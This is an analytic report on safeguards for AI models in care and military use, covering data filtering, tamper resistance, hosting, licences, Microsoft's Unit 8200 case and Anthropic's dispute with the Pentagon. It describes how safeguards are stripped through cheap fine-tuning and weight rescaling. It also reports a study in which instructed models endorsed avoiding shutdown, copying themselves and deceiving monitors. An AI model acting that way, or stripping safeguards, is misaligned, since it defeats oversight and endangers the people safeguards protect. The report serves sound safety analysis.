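Their filter had two stages. A program first checked each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and let it through if it contained fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents passed. A small model then read the rest and decided which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training did. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had caught, about 8% of those in the main phase of training.

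The filtered models performed about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, and much worse on the blocked subject. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful topics.

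A model that lacks certain facts can still use them when someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when testers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could also just read it, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring if the person lacks the training to understand the document.

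They also tried teaching models false biology, hoping this would work even better than leaving them ignorant. It mostly failed and often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them the vocabulary.

Ten thousand steps of training is inexpensive, though it is far more than several hundred. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing if a suitable dataset were available. In their own experiments, they filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict protein sequences much as language models predict text. Fine-tuning the largest model on the removed data restored its lost performance for about $80.

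The larger obstacle may be the dataset. O'Brien and colleagues note that the creators of their biology test spent over $200,000 on it and its related documents, and guess that collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars. If so, almost all of the cost of stripping the safeguard is in the data. This protects well against an amateur on a small budget, but badly against a government laboratory that already has the documents. Once someone publishes a suitable dataset, other attackers need to pay only for computing.

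### The challenge to Deep Ignorance

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues disputed what the long recovery times in *Deep Ignorance* show. They argued that a model can contain no information about a subject and still learn it very quickly.

They prove this with a small example. Suppose a task has two possible inputs, +1 and −1, and the right answer is always the same as the input. A model answers by multiplying the input by a single weight, a. If a is 0, the model always answers 0, which reveals nothing about the task. The error is ½(a − 1)², so the slope at a = 0 is −1, and one update with a step size of 1 moves a to 1. The model then answers perfectly. So no amount of missing information can guarantee that every model will need more than one update to recover.

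They also tested the released models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rescaled some of the filtered model's weights without changing its answers, which took one pass over those weights and no training. Then they fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on biology questions for 293 updates, three times each, and tested them on the fine-tuning questions and on 100 held-out questions.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions |
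|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the training questions, the rescaled filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one, scoring 69.3% against 68.9%. The last row is equally a problem for *Deep Ignorance*. When Rosati, Carbo and colleagues rescaled the unfiltered model, it learned more slowly than the filtered one, even though nothing had been removed from its training data. Slow learning alone is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

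Rosati, Carbo and colleagues are inconsistent about what the result means for filtering. Early in the paper, they call the filtered models' tamper resistance an artifact of how the weights are written and suggest that filtering may provide little or none. In the discussion section, they are more careful and say that the result limits what anyone can certify, not how useful filtering can be.

The experiment supports the careful version of the claim. Accuracy on training questions partly measures memorising, and on the held-back questions the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. There were only 100 of these questions, so the difference could be partly chance, but the result hardly shows that the gap has closed. The comparison is also uneven, because Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used rescaling to speed up learning in the filtered model only. If rescaling also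 sped up learning in the unfiltered model, that model might pull ahead again.

The choice of questions also matters. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, and they removed the questions that models could guess from the answers alone. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues drew on the full set, so their models may have partly learned how to guess the answers. Training with 293 small updates on multiple-choice questions is also a very different attack from training with 10,000 updates on scientific papers.

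The February paper adds some evidence for the challenge. When Rosati, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered model without rescaling it, it reached about 62% accuracy in an average of 126 steps at the highest learning rate they tried. At the next-highest rate, it was still below 48% after 510 steps. A buyer should assume that an adversary can restore some performance on such questions in a few hundred steps, and treat the 10,000-step figure as the result of one set of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

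Filtering may still be worth combining with a stronger method. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical documents and trained on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary updates they made one that pushed the model away from predicting some of the removed documents. The model with about 1 billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's error on medical papers, while a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times for the smallest model to 20 times for the largest.

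This is a large relative gain from a low base. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's original training text. After a longer attack, the model also scored at least as well on medical exam questions as a model trained with individual medical words filtered out. Glarou and Jaggi also measure how slowly a model learns, so the October objection applies to their results.

### Why an ethical machine cannot be ignorant of harm

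O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for scientific facts but not for tendencies, such as being rude, agreeing to harmful requests or following a set of principles. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small share of its training documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in its knowledge. Tendencies do not depend on precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

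They offer this distinction as a hypothesis. If it is right, a developer cannot protect rule-based ethics by leaving documents out of the training data, because following written rules is a tendency and no particular documents give a model the ability to break the rules.

Filtering is also difficult because the same knowledge can be used to protect people or harm them, which is what made the shell-game robot so easy to invert. To detect signs of an overdose, a chatbot needs information about which doses are dangerous. If its makers removed this information, nobody could turn it against a user, but the chatbot could no longer protect the user either.

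Filtering can still remove knowledge that a particular machine doesn't need. A care robot has no use for knowledge of explosives, and a robot that never handles medicine may not need to know about doses. The designer could list the harms the machine should prevent, keep the knowledge needed to predict them, and leave out other dangerous subjects. Filtering would help narrow machines most, because a general assistant has so many jobs that little can safely be left out.

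Military uses are harder to prevent by filtering training data because they often draw on general skills. An army might use a model to translate intercepted messages, summarise reports, plan deliveries or pick out vehicles in photographs. A supermarket could use the same skills to run its warehouses. No set of documents teaches only military logistics, and removing everything about planning would leave a model with little commercial value. An army that needs specialised facts probably has them in its own manuals, and can put them in the prompt or use them for fine-tuning. For other attackers, obtaining this material would be the most expensive part of the attack.

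Defences that make a model resist change suit ethical rules better in principle, since they could protect a tendency as well as a fact. TamperBench suggests that in practice they protect mainly against careless fine-tuning. That still has some value for a hospital, where carelessness may be a more common problem than sabotage.

The published tests also leave out inversion, the change that matters most for an ethical machine. TamperBench measures whether a model will help with harmful requests, and *Deep Ignorance* measures what it knows. To test for inversion, an evaluator could replace TamperBench's harmful requests with ordinary requests for advice and score how often the altered model gives advice that would hurt the user.

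### Who gets to correct the model

Makers need to be able to change their own models, because a rule may turn out to be badly written or a model may start to behave in ways nobody intended. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) distinguishes authorised steering, in which builders and users reliably get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steering, in which attackers get behaviour that the builders disallowed. Safety requires authorised steering to be easy, and security requires unauthorised steering to be hard. With open weights, both groups have much the same tools, so a model that its maker can easily correct is also easy for others to redirect.

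Hoscilowicz illustrated this by adding short instructions to the end of a prompt. The test had 76 scenarios in which a model might avoid shutdown, copy itself or deceive the people monitoring it. A version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights proposed or endorsed such behaviour in 82% of its usable answers when instructed to protect its ability to finish the task, and in 3% when instructed to be transparent and accept being overridden.

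For a version of the same model without training in following instructions, the figures were 60% and 25%. That training made the model respond more strongly to both good and bad instructions. The test is small, and another AI model graded the answers, but a gap of 79 points is unlikely to come from grading errors alone. The test used prompts, however, and Hoscilowicz relies on other people's work to claim that fine-tuning has the same two-sided effect.

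Secure boot partly solves this dilemma for ordinary software, because only the maker can sign a new version. Weights on their own have no equivalent, because an update is arithmetic on a list of numbers that gives the same result whoever runs it. A secret that allowed only the maker to retrain the model would have to survive in a file that adversaries can study and alter for as long as they like.

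The maker can avoid some of the problem by keeping an unprotected copy private and releasing only a version with the defence applied. Whenever it found a mistake, it could correct the private copy, apply the defence to the corrected model and release that. People could keep using the old version, as they can with any open-weight model.

Resistance to alteration can also keep customers from correcting a model's faults, so the original rules matter more as the defence gets stronger. Suppose a hospital found that its model blamed patients, as the Parkinson's robot sometimes did. If the model resisted fine-tuning, the hospital would have to wait for the maker to correct it, and the correction might never come if the maker had closed.

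Hoscilowicz also considers giving people an encrypted model that they can run but cannot practically alter. Computing on encrypted numbers is still orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation, so it is impractical for large language models. Withholding the weights is currently the only widely used way to give a model's maker more control over it than adversaries have.

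## Keeping the system on the maker's servers

Customers of a hosted model don't have its file, so they cannot fine-tune it to remove the refusals. They would have to steal the file or find prompts that make the model break its rules.

Hosting also lets the provider act after the sale. Suppose a company runs a care assistant for a thousand clinics. Each request comes from a known account, so the company can screen and record both the request and the answer. If someone at one clinic starts asking how to talk confused patients into signing over their savings, the company can close that account. If a rule turns out to be faulty, the company can correct it once, and every clinic gets the new version the same day.

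These powers restrain customers but not the provider or a government that can give the provider orders. They also require the clinics to send patients' words to an outside company, a privacy risk that a model running inside the clinic would avoid.

### Where the provider loses control

A provider's control depends on where the model runs and who stands between the provider and the user.

| Arrangement | What the provider can see | How it can stop a use |
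|---|---|---|
| Customer connects directly to the provider's servers | Requests and answers, unless the contract forbids looking | Close the account |
| Contractor resells access to the provider's servers | The contractor's requests, but often not who is behind them | Cut off the contractor and all its customers |
| Model runs on a classified network | Only what the customer lets out | Withhold updates or renewal |
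| Model runs on the customer's device | Only what the device reports | Let a licence expire, if the device checks for one |

Edge deployment, which runs the model on the device itself, gives up the most protection. A drone with a jammed radio cannot reach a data centre, so its maker has a good reason to put the model on board. Anyone who owns or captures the drone may then be able to copy the weights. OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon avoids this problem.

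A classified network has no connection to the public internet. This protects secrets, but it also prevents the provider from monitoring the system. A filter inside the network can still block requests, but its alerts go to the customer. Some of the provider's employees may have security clearances that let them see more, though secrecy laws may forbid them from telling head office.

A defence contractor might build a planning tool on a hosted model and sell it to an army. The provider then sees fragments of text from the contractor's account and has to trust the contractor to check its customers.

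Microsoft (2025) acknowledged similar gaps when it reviewed its work for Israel's defence ministry. It could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft also missed a use of its own servers. Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit comparable to the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, revealed this in August 2025.

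The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. In late 2021 its commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both organisations then built a separate area within Azure, which let the unit store the calls of the wider population. Israeli sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour". According to leaked documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may have belonged to other units.

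Three intelligence sources told the journalists that the military had used the recordings to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza, and often as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it found the excuse in the recordings. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) adds that the military reportedly also used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material.

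Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but Unit 8200 did not have to get around a technical safeguard, because a storage service does not check whose voices are in the files.

Microsoft had already investigated once, announcing in May 2025 that it had reviewed documents, interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms. The journalists found more by drawing on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and a cache of internal Microsoft documents. After they published, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again.

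On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators used Microsoft's own business records and never opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The records included information on the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith said the Guardian's outside sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

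Microsoft presumably held many of the same business records in May, so the first review may have failed because nobody had a specific allegation to check them against. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* attributes Microsoft's action to outside journalism and the legal review that followed, not to staff criticism or whistleblowing. But some of the journalists' sources worked for Microsoft, which suggests that employees had useful information that the company's own review missed.

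Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew. The company said it had been unaware of the surveillance and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. An intelligence source said executives at the Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed, since the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. The Israeli military said Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's findings.

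Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions used by one unit, including cloud storage and AI services, 50 days after the article appeared. Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication, and sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Straight Arrow's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech* reports that an Israeli official told CNN the decision had not impaired the military's operational capabilities.

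Most of Microsoft's business with the ministry continued. The company's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, says Microsoft still provides the ministry with software, cloud services and AI services, including translation. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that the ministry wants to renew its contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026, having moved much of its cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google.

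In December 2025, the campaign group Eko and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained about the matter to Ireland's data protection regulator, which is Microsoft's lead data protection regulator in the European Union. The regulator told reporters it was assessing the complaint (Al-Monitor, 2025). Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft* also describes an allegation that Azure hosts critical parts of an Israeli system for controlling Palestinians' movement.

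The head of Microsoft Israel left in 2026 after an internal investigation. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, report that the inquiry examined whether some employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the military. Several who managed Unit 8200 projects had served in the unit or were still reservists in it. Microsoft does not mention any of the departures in its summary. It promises stricter checks before national security contracts, a review of how it oversees staff with foreign security clearances, periodic policy reviews, more guidance for staff and a new channel for raising concerns anonymously.

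These measures could help Microsoft notice a suspicious project earlier, but none would let it look at a customer's files. A buyer or regulator who relies on hosting as a safeguard should therefore ask what the provider may inspect when it has grounds for suspicion, and how quickly it can act.

### What providers catch themselves

OpenAI has found misuse of its own service, partly because chatbot users often type out what they are doing. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence operations whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. One, from Russia, secretly ran a research centre in Latin America and worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The other, from Iran, placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists.

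The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). These reports revealed much more than a request to translate a paragraph would have. They included information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). More careful operators would not have written such reports on the service.

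Closing the accounts left most of what the Russian operation relied on in place. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to produce campaign material. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

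Blocking whole countries also works poorly. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, but the operators used virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the users behind a pro-Russian campaign, whose accounts OpenAI banned in August, did the same. When an operation uses several companies' models, each provider sees only its own part. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that returned after earlier enforcement and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

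Reports of bans cannot show how often providers detect misuse, because they leave out every operation the provider missed. An evaluator could estimate the rate by having testers open accounts and pursue forbidden projects, some openly and some in small, innocent-looking pieces. The evaluator would record how many projects the provider caught and how much the testers had accomplished before they were caught. The testers' accounts should have the same privacy terms as real customers' accounts, since a provider that reads ordinary users' chats may have promised not to read a government ministry's chats.

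### Fine-tuning without the file

Some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the customer gets access to a private version of the model. This lets the customer influence the weights even though they never leave the provider's servers.

Fine-tuning a model through its maker's own service can remove safeguards cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so the result does not show how well providers' current checks work.

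When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the provider can inspect the training examples, test the new version before the customer uses it, put a separate filter around it and delete it later. The provider can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Gomes argues that the experiment undermines the case for keeping weights private, since the same weakness exists either way, but these controls make that conclusion too strong. A provider that offers fine-tuning should still repeat its safety tests on each customer's version, including tests for inversion, because results for the original model may no longer apply.

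### Substitution

Even if a provider detects every forbidden use and blocks it at once, the customer can go elsewhere. Hosting makes it very hard to strip the safeguard from the weights but has no effect on the cost of a substitute. For Unit 8200, the substitute was apparently another cloud company. One source familiar with the project said it would have been significantly cheaper for the unit to buy its own servers and processors than to use Microsoft's.

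Someone who needs a language model can also download one. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On its index of overall ability, the average gap was similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

This figure may make open models look somewhat better than they are. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how the model handles new work.

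Hosting therefore gives a delay of between four and ten months for a task that only the newest models can do, but none for tasks that much older models do well, such as translating intercepted calls or summarising reports. Open models can already do some dangerous tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that one of them, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates.

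Armed forces have shown interest in models they can run themselves. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military tenders that year had repeatedly referred to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its weights, and that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a combat-support vehicle that used one. In the United States, the company EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned an open-weight OpenAI model on military documents for use without a network connection. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) reports that this small model matched the much larger GPT-5 on most of the company's own military tests. Tenders and company tests are better evidence of demand than of use in the field, but they show that an army can start working with a model without a hosted provider's permission.

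Substitution matters less for a specialised machine. A care robot's model of what upsets a particular patient has no downloadable equivalent, so keeping it on a server could protect it for years. The designer could put only basic functions, such as balance and stopping safely, on the robot so that a lost connection would not endanger the patient.

### Whether to restrict release

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models may make the world less safe. Few countries can train advanced models. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. For most other countries, downloading a model is one of the few ways to have AI that a foreign company cannot switch off. If governments restrict those downloads without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and unapproved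 tools, where nobody can monitor their use of AI.

The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, but it was evading export controls on hardware, not limits on releasing weights. If a company never released a model's weights, smugglers would have no copy to move unless someone stole one. A survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited public AI tools shows that people get around workplace bans, but not what they would do if a model were never released.

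The maker of an open-weight model also already can't see when people run it on their own computers. A restriction can reduce oversight only if it moves people away from somewhere that had it, such as a monitored cloud service. The argument against withholding weights is stronger when comparable models are available from other countries, because withholding then mostly changes whose model people use. If a model is well ahead of anything available to download, withholding its weights at least delays misuse, and the company can still release them later, but it can't take them back once they are released.

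Gomes would instead let weights circulate and put the controls in the chips. Large training runs would leave signed records, the most capable models would run only on approved hardware, and chips would periodically have to prove that they were following the rules. Gomes accepts that older chips would remain outside the system for years, and suggests offline licences for military machines without a network connection. An army that buys its chips abroad might have to accept such a licence, but one whose own country makes them could order chips that don't require it.

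## Holding military customers to limits by licence and contract

A contract can forbid uses that a technical safeguard would miss. For example, it can allow an army to record a suspect's phone calls but ban it from recording a million people's calls indiscriminately, a difference that a filter cannot detect from the call being translated. The ban works only if someone with the right to enforce it learns of a breach and can act on it. Both are difficult because armed forces keep secrets and can put pressure on their suppliers.

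### Licences for models anyone can download

Most open-source licences let people use software for any purpose. Responsible-AI licences, which developers began attaching to released language models in 2022, add a list of forbidden uses. The research collaboration BigScience released its model BLOOM under one that forbids, for example, predicting whether a particular person will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model, or an altered version of it, has to attach the same list.

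Normally only the maker can enforce such a licence. It could sue for breach of contract and perhaps for copyright infringement, though courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights. Some of these licences also reserve a right to restrict use remotely, but this has little effect once someone has copied the weights to their own computer. No maker is known to have sued a military user for breaching a licence's list of forbidden uses.

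A maker can also drop its ban. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models appear in Chinese military tenders, once banned military use in its model licence. In January 2025 it released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows any use.

Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models forbids military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early version of Llama with 13 billion weights to gather intelligence and help with operational decisions. They called the result ChatBIT. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but is not known to have done anything more. It had few options, since it could not recall the downloaded model and a US lawsuit would have had little effect on a Chinese military institute. The breach came to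 light only because the researchers had published a paper about their work.

Within days of that report, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies could use Llama, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It later extended the exception to allied governments. Meta was entitled to make these exceptions because the ban was its own. But the policy now mainly restrains military users who would ask permission and be refused, and the researchers behind ChatBIT used Llama without asking.

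### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter promising not to put weapons on their general-purpose mobile robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look into technical features that would make the robots harder to arm. They said they did not object to the technologies governments already used for defence.

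Nobody outside the companies can enforce this promise. The letter provides for no inspector or penalty, and a bystander injured by an armed robot would probably have no claim under it. A signatory can make the promise partly enforceable by writing it into its terms of sale, as Boston Dynamics had already done for its robot dog Spot, but then only that company can act on a breach, and only against its own customer.

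The Chinese company Unitree shows how little this covers. In May 2024, the Chinese army displayed robot dogs carrying rifles at an exercise in Cambodia, and observers identified at least one as a Unitree model. Unitree said that it did not sell to the military. The year before, US Marines had tested a rocket launcher on what appeared to be another Unitree robot. Both armies could have bought through a dealer, so Unitree may have kept its word while its robots carried weapons. Nobody is known to have held it to account for either case. A customer who wanted an armed robot could also go openly to Ghost Robotics, an American competitor that did not sign the letter and had already let a weapons company mount a rifle on its robot dog.

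### Two exclusions Anthropic could not enforce

A negotiated contract should hold a military customer to limits better than a licence or a pledge, because the customer has signed it and the supplier knows who the customer is. In mid-2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's dates from July.

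Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which Anthropic also described as fully autonomous weapons.

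Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either exclusion. After it supplied the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitor in the government version gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. If a unit had broken the terms, Anthropic would have learned only from someone inside.

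The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing a new deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026, the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

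### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable.

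Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and barred companies that do business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic.

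The formal designation followed on 3 March. Quartz (2026) reports that no American company had received it before. The designation rested on two laws that Congress passed to protect government systems from sabotage and spying: section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the military's national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both laws let officials exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor.

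Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the case against the company in a four-page memorandum. He argued that its restrictive terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that it might disable or alter Claude during a war. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying they were "very close". Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

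### Opposite rulings on the two laws

Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. The table follows both cases through 2026.

| Date | Section 3252, federal court in California | 2018 Act, appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic asks for review |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin blocks the measures temporarily | |
| 8 April | | Three judges decline to suspend the designation |
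| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic and grants a permanent block | |
| 25 September | | The same three judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They refused its request in April because they thought the harm of having a court manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict outweighed one company's financial losses. The designation stayed in place while they considered it.

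In August, Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. In her view, this definition is aimed at hidden acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model, and argued instead that it might poison a future version. Lin saw nothing that made Anthropic more likely to do this than any other software supplier. The procedure was also faulty. The law requires the Secretary to consider milder measures, and nothing showed that he had. The regulations require a risk assessment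 from the Pentagon's intelligence chief, but Michael had written it himself.

The definition in the 2018 Act is similar but also covers someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. In September, two of the three judges read this broadly. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains that they took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive needed. The majority found that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the Act does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

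Henderson also warned that, under the majority's reading, any other supplier willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable immediately becomes a supply-chain risk. This makes such limits hard to draft, because they offer no protection unless they can be enforced, and the power to enforce them can now be grounds for exclusion.

Neither case was over by late November. The full Washington court had not yet decided whether to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected that it would, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the Washington ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In California,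 Lin's ruling was still in effect when the Washington judges decided against Anthropic. Observers expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling. The government's earlier appeal, against the March order, was on hold until the Washington court ruled.

The Washington ruling governs the Pentagon's own purchases, since the designation under the 2018 Act remains in force. Even Lin's order did not require the Pentagon to keep Claude. MeriTalk reports that about two-thirds of the move to other suppliers was complete by June, with OpenAI's and Google's models replacing Claude on classified networks, and that the deadline for removing Anthropic's software was 29 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials were also introducing frontier models tuned for military use. Anthropic defended its contract limit at great expense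 and with some success in court, but the Pentagon was still able to get a model without that limit.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argues that elected leaders should set military limits. He says Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", decisions he thinks belong to the president and the voters, not to technology executives. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Commanders also cannot plan around a tool whose maker might decide halfway through a campaign that the campaign breaks its terms. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, likewise argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful uses.

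Michael cited two incidents as evidence that the worry was real. He said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its exclusions. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. The proposed phone call is more troubling because, even if Anthropic meant it as a concession, a commander who needs a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation faces something close to a veto.

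Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the weapons exclusion by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He defended the surveillance exclusion by arguing that existing law was not written for what AI can do. A search that once took an analyst weeks for one person might take a model minutes for thousands, so surveillance that used to be impractical could now be easy and lawful.

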